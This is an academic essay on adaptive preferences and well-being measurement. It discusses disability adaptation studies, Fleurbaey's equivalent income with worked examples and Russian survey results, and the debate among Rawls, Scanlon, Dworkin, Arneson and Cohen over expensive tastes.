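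Breakey (2010), in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, defends only one kind of adaptation, in which someone stops wanting what she can't have because wanting it makes her unhappy. He calls this Hellenistic adaptation, after the Stoics and Epicureans, and thinks critics have confused it with other changes of mind. In those, someone who can't have a thing may still want it but think it wrong to want it, decide that nothing she wants matters, come to believe without evidence that the thing is bad, or work up a dislike of it that vanishes as soon as she can have it. Vasanti's case isn't Hellenistic adaptation, because she never stopped wanting the beatings to end. Teschl and Comim, in *Adaptive Preferences and Capabilities*, likewise argue that adaptation can be good or bad and that the usual criticism took a narrow view of it. They think resignation is a better name for what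 Sen and Nussbaum describe.

Breakey's case rests partly on happiness. A person who wants what she can't have is disappointed, worries about things outside her control, finds the wanting itself uncomfortable, and spends time and money on it that could go toward her other wants. He also thinks that wanting less can make her more autonomous, since anyone who controls the things she wants has power over her. And he doesn't see why the change has to be as deliberate as Elster requires. Someone who burns her photographs of a former lover is shaping her own wants, even though she isn't following a Stoic regimen.

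But Breakey accepts that these reasons have limits. A woman in an illiberal country may be wise to stop wanting a career. If she concludes that careers are bad for women in general, including her daughters, she is making the fox's mistake. Her preference is a good reason not to push her into a job, but it doesn't justify closing jobs to anyone else. His defence is also more convincing for a hopeless love than for an injustice that people could end. If all the women in a village sensibly stop wanting clean water, nobody will ask the government for it. They could stop longing for the water and still demand it as their right, but that takes unusual self-control.

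The philosopher Dale Dorsey argues that if adaptive preferences are problematic, it can't be because they are adaptive. Two comparisons make this plausible. Suppose two women are content to eat too little, one because she got used to poverty and the other because she has never cared about food. If eating too little is bad for them, it is presumably as bad for one as for the other. Now suppose two men have adapted, one by giving up his dream of flying and the other his hope of seeing a doctor. They adapted in the same way, but only the second case is troubling. In both comparisons, something other than adaptation, such as hunger or the lack of a doctor, explains what is wrong. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2021) responds to Dorsey by arguing that some adaptive preferences, though not all, are irrational at first sight.

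Dorsey's argument is hard to answer if the question is what makes a preference bad for someone. It is less damaging to Sen, who was asking what contentment is evidence of. If people grow content with whatever they have, their contentment is poor evidence of what they have, even if there is nothing wrong with being content.

Some preferences are also bad to acquire but good to satisfy once a person has them. Breakey imagines Amy, whose parents hoped to make a fortune from her talent and forced her to practise tennis throughout her childhood. She is now free of them, still loves the game, and would feel a deep loss if anyone stopped her playing. Her parents wronged her, but banning her from tennis would only harm her again. Baber thinks even people who have acquired a taste for bad conditions are typically better off if they get what they now want.

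So the right answer about Ben may depend on his age when we ask. When he was sixteen, his school should have taught him the subjects he needed, but having to retrain at forty would still be bad for him. This works for Ben and Amy because neither an office job nor tennis does them much damage. But if a woman has learned to want less food than she needs, giving her what she wants will keep harming her, though ignoring her wishes might harm her too.

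### What disabled people report

Evidence that deprivation lowers people's aspirations is mixed. Tania Burchardt's analysis of the 1970 British Cohort Study, which Robeyns cites, found that people's goals depended on their social and economic background. Among sixteen-year-olds who could have continued in full-time education, past deprivation strongly influenced whether they chose to. However, some who left may have wanted to stay but needed a wage, the kind of case Khader warns about. In development studies, David Clark concluded that the evidence gave the adaptation argument only limited support.

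The problem is more acute with disability, because disabled people and outsiders often disagree about how good the same lives are. In 1999 the sociologist Gary Albrecht and the anthropologist Patrick Devlieger published a study based on interviews with 153 disabled people. Of those with moderate or serious disabilities, 54 per cent rated their quality of life as good or excellent. Albrecht and Devlieger called this a paradox, since most outsiders would think such lives undesirable. But nearly half didn't rate their lives so highly, and interviews at a single time can't show how anyone would have answered without the disability.

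Researchers can learn more from panel surveys, because the same people answer them before and after becoming disabled. In 2007 the psychologist Richard Lucas used two such surveys to study 679 Germans and 272 Britons who became disabled. Their life satisfaction fell by between 0.40 and 1.27 standard deviations and recovered little in the following years. In 2008 the economists Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee, using British data and fixed effects, found more recovery, with people regaining about half of the initial loss after a moderate disability and about 30 per cent after a severe one.

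The two studies disagree about how much people recover, but neither found that they recover completely. This counts against the view that people's demands shrink to fit whatever happens to them, because then the surveys would show no lasting loss. It also casts doubt on the claim, used in Benatar's argument, that a year after becoming paraplegic, people are about as happy as they were before.

One possible explanation for the partial recovery is that disabled people's reports are distorted. They may have lowered their aspiration level, or begun to use the scale more leniently, as Kaiser found people do after other misfortunes. If so, their lives are going worse than they say.

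Or perhaps outsiders misjudge disabled lives. Someone who imagines losing the use of her legs probably thinks of the first terrible weeks and not of ordinary life five years later. By then she may have learned new skills, changed her work and made new friends, and her life may really have improved. Albrecht and Devlieger's interviewees connected a good quality of life with good relationships and a balance between body, mind and spirit, which outsiders can easily overlook. Outsiders may also blame the impairment for harm caused by stairs without a ramp.

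It would be unfair to simply assume that people who demand little have adapted to their circumstances. If we treat a disabled person's complaints as proof that she is suffering and her contentment as proof that she has adapted, nothing she says could show that her life is going well. Outsiders' judgments are also shaped by what they are used to, and someone who has always been able to walk may exaggerate how much a good life depends on it.

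A better approach is to check for the facts we would expect under each of the two readings. If people have only become more lenient, the corrections based on memory and calibration questions should remove most of the recovery. If they have lowered their aspirations, they should say that a good enough life now takes less than it used to, while their days go no better than in the first year. If their lives have improved, records of their moods, work and friendships should improve along with their answers. Some people may lower their aspirations while their lives also improve, so the investigator may have to work out how much of the recovery comes from each.

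Investigators can also ask what people would give up for a cure. Suppose two women each reported a life satisfaction of 7 before an accident left them unable to walk, and both have since returned to 7. One would pay several years' wages to walk again, so she lost something that her satisfaction score doesn't reflect. The other wouldn't pay anything, which might be sour grapes, but it would be odd to assume so about someone who has lived both ways and whose days are going well.

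## Comparing people by their preferences instead of their satisfaction

The two women who can no longer walk are equally satisfied, but only one would much prefer a life in which she could walk. Fleurbaey and colleagues argue that welfare economists should compare people by their preferences instead of their satisfaction. In their model, satisfaction depends on a person's life, f, her preference ordering, R, and her aspirations, A. They would keep f and R and leave out A. They argue from what they call individual sovereignty, the principle that a person's own considered view of what makes a life good should determine how good her life is.

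### Satisfied people who would still change places

Their main example compares an average Icelander with a university degree and an average person in Sierra Leone with no schooling. In the figures they use, the Icelander can expect to live 81.5 years on an income of $36,510, and the Sierra Leonean 41.8 years on $806. Even if each had got used to these conditions and they were equally satisfied, both would almost certainly prefer the Icelandic life. Anyone who judges lives by satisfaction has to call these two equally good, and both people would disagree.

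The same reasoning applies to economic growth. People in the 1960s would gladly have accepted twice their income and ten more years of life, even if they expected to be no more satisfied, and people in the 2000s would hate to go back.

These examples support what Fleurbaey and his co-authors call the Same-Preference Principle. If two people rank lives the same way, the one whose life comes higher in their shared ranking is better off, however satisfied either is. By this principle, the two marathon runners did equally well, because they finished in the same time and both prefer faster times.

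A life satisfaction theorist could reply that people sometimes prefer a life for reasons other than their own good. Heathwood's student ranks her life without meat above her old one, though it is worse for her. The Sierra Leonean might want to move to Iceland mainly to send money to his parents. So the principle is convincing only if R ranks lives by how good they are for the person living them, which surveys rarely measure. But people don't want to escape extreme poverty and live forty years longer only for other people's sake, so the example is still fairly convincing.

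### Why having more of everything doesn't settle it

The Same-Preference Principle doesn't help when people rank lives differently. A natural addition, which economists call dominance, is that someone who has more of everything than another person is better off, whatever the two prefer. But this conflicts with respecting each person's own ranking.

Suppose two things matter in life, company and achievement. Ana values a life at company + 3 × achievement, and Ben values one at 3 × company + achievement. Each of them could lead either of two lives:

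| | Company | Achievement | Value to that person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, sociable | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| Ana, writing | 1 | 5 | 16 |
| Ben, sociable | 4 | 1 | 13 |
| Ben, ambitious | 2 | 6 | 12 |

The last column only shows how each person ranks the two lives, so we can't compare Ana's 11 with Ben's 13. But we can reason as follows.

1. Ana is better off writing than sociable, because she ranks writing higher.
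2. Sociable Ana is better off than sociable Ben, because she has more of both goods.
3. Ben is better off sociable than ambitious, because he ranks the sociable life higher.
4. Ambitious Ben is better off than writing Ana, because he has more of both goods.

Together, these steps imply that writing Ana is better off than writing Ana, which is impossible. We have to give up either dominance or respect for each person's ranking.

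Fleurbaey and colleagues give up dominance as a general rule, so someone can have less of everything than another person and still count as better off. In *Inequality, income, and well-being*, Decancq, Fleurbaey and Schokkaert (2013) accept this result for two imaginary people, Ann and Bob. Bob can be poorer and in worse health than Ann but better off, because he cares much less about health. A city official who had to place Bob behind Ann in the queue for help might reasonably feel uneasy.

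They can keep dominance for a narrow range of lives, such as lives in full health that differ only in income. The range can't be much wider. Suppose it included two lives, F and G, neither of which has more of everything than the other, and suppose one person prefers F and another prefers G. Within the range, two people leading the same life count as equally well off. So the first person in F is as well off as the second in F, who would be better off in G. The second person in G is as well off as the first in G, who would be better off in F. The first person in F would then again be better off than herself in the same life.

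### Equivalent income

This leads to a measure called equivalent income. We choose a reference level for health and every other condition except income. A person's equivalent income is the income at which she would rank a life with those reference levels equal to her actual life. The economist Paul Samuelson used an early version in the 1970s to compare people who face different prices.

For a simple case, suppose that only income and health matter, and that a person's satisfaction is

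S = a + ln(income) + c × health

Health runs from 0 to 1. The number a is higher for people who are easily satisfied, and c is higher for those who care more about health. Nora is demanding (a = −6), earns 40,000 and has a health of 0.5. Tom is undemanding (a = −3), earns 20,000 and is in full health. Both have a c of 1. Nora's satisfaction is about 5.1 and Tom's is about 7.9.

Let the reference be full health. Nora's equivalent income, y*, is the income at which she would be exactly as satisfied in full health as she is now:

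a + ln(y*) + c = a + ln(40,000) + 0.5c

The a is the same on both sides, so it drops out. In general,

equivalent income = income × exp(−c(1 − health))

Nora's equivalent income is therefore 24,261, which means she would give up 15,739 a year for full health. Tom is already in full health, so his is 20,000. Nora is better off than Tom although she reports much less satisfaction.

If Nora cared twice as much about health, with a c of 2, her equivalent income would be 14,715 and she would be worse off than Tom. So caring more about something she lacks lowers her equivalent income, but having high standards doesn't. Strict marking doesn't lower it either, because adding the same number to all her answers, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, doesn't change which lives she ranks equal.

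Ana and Ben have the same income and health. If they also rank lives in the same way, they have the same equivalent income, and the gap between their satisfaction scores of 5 and 8 doesn't matter. But suppose they each earn 30,000, and Ana would give up a quarter of that to have published her novel. If publication is one of the conditions being compared, and the reference is having published, her equivalent income is 22,500. Ben wouldn't pay anything to have published a novel, so his is still 30,000. Ana then counts as worse off because of what she wants, though not because she is hard to satisfy.

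Many economists used to think that rankings alone could not yield a sensible measure. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings into a social ranking can meet a few mild-looking conditions. One condition is that the social ranking of two options may depend only on how people rank those two. Fleurbaey (2008), in *Willingness-to-pay and the equivalence approach*, points out that equivalent income breaks this condition because it also uses how people rank the two options against a third, such as an imaginary life in full health. He sees no compelling reason to ignore that information.

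### Who is worst off in Russia

To calculate real equivalent incomes, economists need to know how people rank lives. Fleurbaey and colleagues estimate these rankings from satisfaction surveys. They assume that if a person's aspirations stay fixed, she is more satisfied with one life than with another exactly when she prefers it. If better health raises people's satisfaction as much as doubling their spending does, they presumably rank the two improvements equally.

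In a preliminary paper, they apply the method to 5,340 Russians surveyed in 2000, who rated their satisfaction on a five-point scale. They count household spending, health, housing and unemployment as the parts of life to compare, and also allow for age, sex, education, marriage and religion. If one of these personal characteristics changes how much people mind poor health or unemployment, they treat the effect as a difference in preferences. If it only raises or lowers satisfaction regardless of people's circumstances, they treat it as a difference in aspirations and leave it out. Health mattered more to older and more educated people. Unemployment greatly reduced the satisfaction of people with higher education but had no clear effect on anyone else's.

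The reference values are perfect health, not being unemployed, and housing of median value. The table describes the worst-off fifth of people by each of three measures. Health is scored from 1 to 5.

| Worst-off fifth by | Average spending | Average health | Average age | Unemployed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | 1,088 | 2.96 | 48 | 12.9% |
| Satisfaction | 3,409 | 2.85 | 47 | 14.2% |
| Equivalent spending | 2,096 | 2.26 | 60 | 14.4% |

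The least satisfied people spend over 60 per cent more than those with the lowest equivalent spending, and they are healthier and thirteen years younger. A government that went by satisfaction would therefore help rather different people from one that went by equivalent spending. Across the whole sample, the rank correlation between the two measures is only 0.33.

But some of the estimates are hard to believe. The fifth of people with the lowest equivalent spending actually spend 2,096 on average, but their equivalent spending averages only 31. Taken literally, this means they would give up about 98.5 per cent of their spending for perfect health, a job and median housing, though nobody could live on what was left. The figure is so low partly because spending has little effect on satisfaction in the survey. One possible reason is that people who spend more also expect more. They may strongly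 prefer their higher spending without being much more satisfied, and the method would then wrongly imply that they care little about money.

Fleurbaey and his co-authors notice the same difficulty with education. More educated Russians were no more satisfied than others. They may not have valued their education, or they may have valued it but come to expect more because of it. A survey from a single year can't distinguish these explanations.

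Decancq, Fleurbaey and Schokkaert (2016), in *Well-being Inequality and Preference Heterogeneity*, use nine rounds of the same survey, from 1995 to 2005. Because many of the same people answered repeatedly, they can use fixed effects to remove any permanent difference in aspirations. They also add late payment of wages, which was common in Russia in the 1990s. With b₁ for the weight of the logarithm of spending, bⱼ for the weight of another part of life, and gapⱼ for how far a person falls short of the reference in it,

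equivalent spending = spending × exp(−Σ (bⱼ / b₁) × gapⱼ)

The weights differ between sixteen groups, defined by whether people are rural, under 33, male and highly educated. For city dwellers without higher education, b₁ is roughly 0.26, and the weight of unemployment is about 0.57 for a man of 33 or over and 0.01 for a woman under 33. On these rough figures, being unemployed lowers the man's equivalent spending by about 89 per cent and the woman's by about 4 per cent, even if their actual spending doesn't fall.

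These differences matter for inequality. When Decancq and his co-authors gave everyone the same average weights, inequality in equivalent spending fell substantially, partly because people with poor housing tended to be those who minded it most. When they instead gave everyone the same average conditions and kept the different weights, some inequality remained, because everyone then fell short of the reference by the same amount but didn't mind it equally.

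However, the method estimates preferences for groups rather than individuals, so unemployment gets the same weight for a young woman who is desperate for a job as for one who is glad to be at home. Fixed effects can't remove the influence of aspirations that change with a person's circumstances, or of the more lenient ratings that Kaiser found people give after losing a job, so these estimates may understate how much people mind unemployment. The method also depends on ratios between effects, which Kaiser and Lepinteur found to be sensitive to uneven steps on the answer scale.

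The finding that the choice of measure matters is more secure than any particular estimate. *Happiness, Equivalent Incomes and Respect for Individual Preferences* (2015) reports, from survey rounds between 1995 and 2003, that different measures identify different groups as worst off. Using European surveys from 2008 and 2010, Decancq and Schokkaert found that the growth of well-being looked remarkably different when they accounted for inequality and for aspects of life other than income.

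### Asking people what they would give up

Investigators can also ask Nora directly how much income she would give up for full health. Subtracting her answer from her income gives her own equivalent income, without any need to know her satisfaction. Or they can ask her to choose between several described lives, varying income and health across questions. *Preference elicitation methods and equivalent income* (Da Costa, Decancq and colleagues, 2024) compares these methods. Direct questions are better at showing what each individual prefers. Choices between described lives show more about how people trade one good for another, but investigators usually have to pool many people's answers.

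The main worry is that people wouldn't actually pay what they say they would. In reviews of studies that compared stated with actual payments, mostly for environmental goods, the stated amounts were about twice the actual ones on average, with a median ratio of 1.4. Suppose Nora says she would give up 20,000 for full health but would really give up only 10,000. Her equivalent income is then 30,000 rather than 20,000, which puts her well above Tom instead of level with him.

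Investigators can't simply halve everyone's answer, because people may understate what they would give up for health. Economists calculate the value of a statistical life from what people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death. Da Costa and colleagues cite averages of $10.3 million from surveys and $13.5 million from people's actual choices. Reminding people that they tend to exaggerate helps only a little. Investigators can rarely check what people would really give up for perfect health, since nobody can sell it to them.

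Nora may not have a precise answer either. If she would certainly give up 10,000 but certainly not 20,000, her equivalent income is somewhere between 20,000 and 30,000. She is then better off than a healthy person on 18,000, but we can't rank her against a healthy person on 25,000. Using a range seems more honest than forcing her to name a figure, and it still lets us make many comparisons.

### Choosing the reference

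The most common objection to equivalent income is that the result depends on the reference. Suppose Nora has a c of 2 and Tom has a c of 1. With full health as the reference, Nora's equivalent income is 14,715 and Tom's is 20,000. With half health as the reference, Nora's is 40,000, because she is already in half health. Tom's is 32,974, the income he would need in half health to be as well off as he is now. Nora is therefore worse off than Tom when the reference is full health but better off when it is half health, though nothing about their lives or preferences has changed.

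Decancq and colleagues propose that the reference should be a situation in which we would be willing to compare people by income alone, however much their preferences differ. Full health meets this condition, because if two people are both healthy, it doesn't matter that one would hate to be ill and the other would hardly mind. Half health does not, because if two people are equally ill and equally rich, the one who suffers more from the illness seems worse off.

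The rule works well for health and unemployment but less well for housing, where no level is obviously normal. The 2008 Russian study uses median housing, while the 2016 study uses housing better than about 90 per cent of people have. Because people want different working hours, Da Costa and colleagues mention using each person's own ideal. This would be risky for achievement, which has no upper limit. If Ana's ideal is a Nobel Prize and Ben's is a tidy garden, she may count as far worse off than he is just because her ideal is grander.

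Fleurbaey admits that choosing a reference is an ethical decision but denies that it is therefore arbitrary, since principles of fairness can determine the choice. In one of his examples, people differ in productivity and in how much they value leisure. The principle that the market needs no correction when everyone is equally productive helps determine which reference to use. But someone who rejects that principle may choose another reference and rank the same people differently.

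He also discusses an objection by the economists Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson, that adding up equivalent incomes can favour inequality. Suppose two people will each eat a first slice of bread dry but want a pat of butter with every further slice, and slices and pats cost 1 each. Both people have one slice and one pat. Each has an equivalent income of 1, because one dry slice would satisfy them just as well. Now take a tenth of a slice from one and give it to the other. The loser's equivalent income falls to 0.9. The winner's rises to 1.2, because she would have to buy 1.1 slices and a tenth of a pat to be equally satisfied. The total has risen from 2 to 2.1, so a government that added up equivalent incomes would approve of taking bread from one of two equally well-off people to give to the other.

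One way to avoid this is to give absolute priority to whoever is worst off, but many people would find that too extreme. The objection is less serious for the city's decision about the retraining place, because the city only needs to know which of Ana and Ben is worse off, and it can compare their equivalent incomes without adding them up.

### What counts as part of a life

Someone also has to decide which conditions to include. The 2008 study leaves out marriage, although married Russians were more satisfied. Fleurbaey and colleagues explain that they want a measure for policies that redistribute resources, and that inequalities in private life don't justify redistribution. They accept that the opposite view is defensible. Their reason concerns what governments should do, not what is good for people. As a result, the measure treats a widower's misery over his wife's death like the dissatisfaction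 of a man who expects too much.

The same happens with anything the survey doesn't cover. Their final model explains only about 23 per cent of the variation in satisfaction, and they attribute the rest to people's frames of reference. But some of the rest must come from real troubles the survey left out, such as bullying managers and estranged brothers. If Ana answers 5 because her manager bullies her, and the survey has no question about managers, her equivalent income won't reflect the bullying.

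Amartya Sen objected that measures of this kind ignore how people feel. If two people have the same income, health and ranking of lives, they have the same equivalent income even if one is ecstatic and the other miserable. Fleurbaey and his co-authors can reply that f may include feelings, so the two don't lead the same life. This is a good reply, but it means aspirations can matter after all. Ana's high standards lower her equivalent income if they leave her disappointed every evening and she would give up income to be rid of the disappointment, but not if she just rates her life as not yet good enough and enjoys her evenings. That seems the right way to treat her, though the Russian studies don't include feelings among the conditions.

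### Rankings that have adapted

Leaving out aspirations deals with only some adaptive preferences. Baber argued that Vasanti still ranked a life without beatings above her own. If safety is one of the conditions, her equivalent income will be low no matter how resigned she is. But Ben came to rank office work above architecture after architecture was out of reach, and his equivalent income is based only on his new ranking.

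Suppose Nora has been ill for so long that she no longer sees the point of health, and her c falls from 2 to 0.2. Her equivalent income rises from 14,715 to 36,193, though she is no healthier or richer. If she has found new activities that illness doesn't interrupt, she may really be much better off. If she has forgotten what it is like to be well, the new figure is misleading.

Fleurbaey and colleagues would respect a ranking only when there is no reason to think it flawed, such as misinformation or questionable social customs. They are right that satisfaction is no better in such cases, because someone with a distorted ranking probably has distorted aspirations too. But economists who use equivalent income still need a way to tell which rankings to trust, such as checking whether Nora keeps hers after a month of good health.

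### Other ways to compare people with different preferences

Besides equivalent income, another way to put different preferences on a common scale is to give everyone a score from 0 to 1 based on the risks they would take. A score of 0 stands for destitution and 1 for a healthy life on 80,000 a year. Suppose a person could gamble, with the good life if she wins and destitution if she loses. Her score is the chance of winning at which she would be indifferent between gambling and keeping the life she has. Health economists use such gambles to measure how bad illnesses are, with 0 for death and 1 for good health.

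However, these scores depend on how cautious people are. Suppose two healthy people both earn 20,000 and both prefer more money to less. The bolder one would gamble if the chance of success were above 25 per cent, and the other only if it were above 50 per cent. Their scores are 0.25 and 0.5, so the cautious person counts as twice as well off, though they lead the same life and would rank any two guaranteed lives the same way. It is hard to see why being afraid to gamble would make anyone's present life better, even if caution is part of a person's preferences and the two therefore don't really have the same preferences.

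In another version, 0 is the worst life by a person's own ranking and 1 is the best. This treats everyone as having the same amount at stake, so the difference between the best and worst lives counts as much for a man to whom nothing matters much as for someone who cares intensely about everything. It may also penalise ambition. If Ana learns of a better life than any she had considered, that life becomes her new 1 and her score goes down, though her own life hasn't changed.

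The economist John Harsanyi proposed comparing people by what are now called extended preferences. He would ask someone whether they would rather be Ana, with her circumstances and tastes, or Ben, with his, rather than asking, as we usually do, which life they would prefer given their own tastes. If everyone gave the same answer, we could rank Ana's life against Ben's without choosing a reference point such as full health.

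Harsanyi thought people would agree if they knew enough. Causes such as upbringing and temperament make their preferences differ, and he argued that we can include those causes in the descriptions of the lives they are comparing. Everyone would then judge the same complete descriptions by the same psychological laws. The philosopher John Broome objected that what causes a preference is different from what the preference is about. A musician might rather be Ana and a gardener might rather be Ben. We could explain their answers by how they grew up, and even add both upbringings to the descriptions, but they might still disagree.

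Extended preferences also don't tell us whether to ignore aspirations. Someone who values peace of mind might choose to be Ben because he is so easily satisfied, while someone who admires ambition might choose to be Ana because she is harder to satisfy. Fleurbaey and colleagues avoid this disagreement by asking only what each person would give up to change the rest of her life, not whether it is better to be a demanding person.

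## Deciding what is owed to people who demand more

Suppose the city calculates equivalent incomes and finds that Ana is worse off than Ben, because she would give up a quarter of her income to have published her novel. A year's paid leave to write might then be very good for her, but it doesn't follow that other taxpayers should pay for it, because something that is good for her isn't necessarily something she can claim from others. People can also have a claim to something that doesn't benefit them. Ben has a right to vote even if he never uses it and his life would go just as well without it.

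The economist Kenneth Arrow supplied the standard example for this debate in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice* (1973). He imagined one person who is satisfied with water and soy flour and another who is desperate without plovers' eggs and claret from before the insect phylloxera ruined French vineyards in the nineteenth century.

### What equal satisfaction would cost

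Suppose the city has 40,000 a year to divide between Mary, the plain eater, and Louis, the claret drinker. Mary gets one unit of satisfaction from every 100 she receives, and Louis gets one from every 300.

| The city aims at | Mary receives | Louis receives | Mary's satisfaction | Louis's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal money | 20,000 | 20,000 | 200 | 67 |
| Equal satisfaction | 10,000 | 30,000 | 100 | 100 |
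| Equal satisfaction, once Louis needs 900 a unit | 4,000 | 36,000 | 40 | 40 |
| The greatest total | 40,000 | 0 | 400 | 0 |

Neither equalising satisfaction nor maximising its total seems a fair way to divide money between Louis and Mary. If the city equalises satisfaction, Louis gets three times as much money as Mary, and if he then develops a taste for even rarer wines, Mary pays for most of it. A utilitarian who wants to maximise total satisfaction would give Mary everything, because she gets more satisfaction from each pound.

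It matters how Louis came by his tastes. In *What Is Equality?* (1981), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave Louis his name and had him cultivate his tastes deliberately. Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, contrasts him with Paul, who loves photography but can't afford it. Paul hates fishing, which is cheap, and couldn't have helped hating it, so his life is much less pleasant than that of Fred, who loves fishing. Arrow gives the example of a haemophiliac who needs treatment costing about $4,000 a year, at 1973 prices, to be nearly as safe from bleeding as other people. Louis, Paul and the haemophiliac all need more money than others to be equally satisfied, but most people would feel very differently about paying for each of them.

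### Rawls on responsibility for one's ends

The philosopher John Rawls proposed comparing people by their shares of primary goods, which are things people need whatever they want from life, such as basic liberties, opportunities, income and wealth. By this measure, Louis and Mary are equally well off if they have the same primary goods.

Rawls answered Arrow in "Social Unity and Primary Goods", a chapter of Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). He argued that people can adjust what they want to what they can expect to have, so their preferences don't simply happen to them. Mary has presumably made this adjustment, and it would be unfair to give her less in order to spare Louis the results of his own lack of foresight or self-discipline.

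Rawls called this a social division of responsibility. Society guarantees everyone's liberties and opportunities and a fair share of the other primary goods, and each person fits her aims to her share. Wanting something intensely gives nobody a claim to it, just as believing something strongly doesn't make it true. Religious toleration already works this way, since a man who detests his neighbour's worship doesn't gain a say over it by detesting it more. Rawls also said that shares of primary goods aren't meant to measure psychological well-being. So Louis may be right that he is less satisfied than Mary, but that doesn't oblige her to make up the difference.

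Paul gets nothing extra either, and this is harder to defend. Cohen finds Rawls inconsistent about responsibility. Rawls opposed rewarding people for effort, partly because their natural abilities influence how hard they try and nobody can separate that influence from what they deserve credit for. He also wrote that people have only "some part" in forming their preferences, yet he would have them bear the full cost of expensive tastes while earning no reward for effort, for which they are also partly responsible. Rawls might reply that people can plan their lives better if they know in advance that their shares won't depend on their tastes, but Paul never planned to dislike fishing.

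Rawls set the haemophiliac aside by assuming that everyone's health was within a normal range. He suggested that legislators could later decide how much to spend on ordinary illness, and conceded that if nobody could work out an answer even for that, he might have to give up the idea of primary goods. Arrow had already pointed out that adding health to the list of primary goods brings back the index problem, since someone then has to weigh health against income.

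### Scanlon on urgency

Most people would help the haemophiliac before Louis without asking which of them was less satisfied. In *Preference and urgency*, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon (1975) tries to explain this by arguing that we judge how urgent a claim is by what the person needs, not by how strongly she wants something. His example is a man who would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The monument matters to him at least as much as food does, but he has a weaker claim to strangers' help with the monument than with food, even if the monument would cost them no more.

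If the strangers give him money for food, he may well spend it on the monument. A desire theorist might say he has done what is best for himself. Scanlon could agree, because he is describing what the man can ask of others.

On Scanlon's view, the haemophiliac has a strong claim and Louis has a weak one. Paul's claim is about as weak as Louis's, because Scanlon thinks it hardly matters how a person acquired an interest. As Cohen reconstructs the argument, if people can choose to take up an interest, they might never have had it. That makes the interest peripheral, however much it matters to those who have it, and peripheral interests aren't urgent.

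Cohen makes two objections. Suppose two people have equally expensive interests that they can't get rid of. One took hers up knowing what it would cost, and the other acquired hers by accident. Cohen thinks that we might help the first out of charity but that the second has a claim of justice. He also doubts that everyone shares every urgent interest. Many people have no religion, yet we think believers have an urgent claim to practise theirs. Scanlon answers that religion "or something like it" is central to anyone's life. Cohen asks what counts as something like religion. If it only has to matter a great deal to the person, Scanlon is measuring claims by how much people care after all.

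The same difficulty arises with Paul. Few people are interested in photography, but nearly everyone needs some absorbing way to spend free time. Paul's claim looks trivial if his interest is described as photography and fairly serious if it is described as having an absorbing pastime, so Scanlon needs a rule for how generally to describe an interest.

### Dworkin on equal resources

Dworkin begins with a father writing his will. One of his children is blind, one is a playboy with expensive tastes, one is a sculptor who works in costly materials, and one is a poet with humble needs. The goal of equal welfare would explain why the blind child should get more, but it would also mean that the playboy should get more, which hardly anyone accepts.

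Dworkin also describes a couple much like Ben and Ana. Jack and Jill are equally healthy and successful and enjoy their days about equally. Jack thinks any busy, engaged life is valuable. Jill is "much more demanding" and thinks such a life achieves almost nothing, so she rates her own life low while Jack rates his high. Dworkin sees no reason to transfer money from Jack to Jill, because they differ in their beliefs about what makes a life valuable, not in how well their lives are going. Sumner would disagree that their lives are going equally well, since on his theory Jill's verdict could make her worse off. But even he could accept that Jack owes her nothing.

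Dworkin thinks we should compare how much each person can reasonably regret. A person can reasonably regret not getting her fair share of the world's wealth, but not missing the life she would have had with an unfairly large share. So we need to know what Jill's fair share is before we can say how much she can reasonably regret, which means we can't define her fair share as whatever would make her regrets equal to Jack's. Cohen replies that we might define fair shares as those that give people equal opportunities for welfare. His reply is consistent with what Dworkin says about Jill, because her high standards don't show that she has had fewer opportunities than Jack.

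Dworkin would equalise resources instead. According to Pomona College's course page on the theory, he would first divide goods by auction. If everyone bids with the same purchasing power, nobody should end up preferring another person's bundle to her own, a condition called the envy test. Louis can bid for claret, but he will have less left for other things. For disabilities, Dworkin asks how much insurance people would have bought if they hadn't known who would need it. Most people would presumably have insured against haemophilia, so the haemophiliac gets his treatment.

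Paul gets no help with photography. He can afford fishing tackle as easily as Fred can, so he has no complaint under the envy test, even though fishing tackle is no use to him.

### Tastes people couldn't help having

The philosopher Richard Arneson would give people equal opportunities for welfare and let them bear the results of their choices. Louis could have been as satisfied as Mary on the same money if he hadn't cultivated his taste, so he has no claim. Paul has a claim because he never had as good a chance of an enjoyable life as Fred. The haemophiliac also has a claim if his illness reduces his opportunities for welfare.

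Cohen agrees about Louis and Paul but thinks welfare is only part of what matters. Dickens's Tiny Tim is cheerful by nature and needs little to be happy, but egalitarians would still give him a wheelchair. Cohen also imagines a man who can move his arms better than most people but suffers severe pain afterwards, which an expensive medicine would prevent. The man isn't short of any ability, so a theory that looks only at resources can't explain why he should have the medicine. Cohen therefore calls for equal access to "advantage", which includes resources and welfare. He would help the neighbour who needs 23 degrees partly because being cold is unpleasant, whether or not it stops her doing anything.

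Cohen admits that he can't say exactly what counts as an advantage, or how to compare one kind with another. He relies on this vagueness when he discusses Jude, who needed very little money until he read Hemingway and developed a taste for bullfights. Jude still needs less than most people to be equally satisfied. Arneson would have to keep him poor, because Jude could have stayed content with less, and Dworkin would give him a full share. Cohen would pay for him to see bullfights in Spain but allow some deduction from his share because he is so easily satisfied.

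Officials would also have to find out whether people chose their tastes. Cohen jokes about a caller from the Ministry of Equality who asks whether you are unusually happy today. He thinks such intrusion is a reason not to pursue equality of welfare fully, but that it doesn't show the ideal is mistaken. He also accepts that his view may depend on whether people have free will. But choices can be more or less free, and he suggests that the more a person knew when she chose, the less she can complain about the result. Louis probably knew the price of claret, but it is much harder to say what a boy of twelve knew when he first picked up a camera.

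### Tastes a person stands by

Dworkin would not compensate people for expensive tastes they are glad to have, since they can hardly call such tastes a misfortune. He makes an exception for cravings. If a person wishes he didn't have an expensive taste because it interferes with his life, Dworkin treats it as a handicap.

Cohen thinks this confuses the taste with the cost of satisfying it. A man who loves Alban Berg's music may be very glad of his taste and still think it bad luck that concerts cost so much. He might refuse free therapy that would leave him content with something cheaper, because he thinks Berg is better. Cohen believes it could still be right to subsidise his concert-going.

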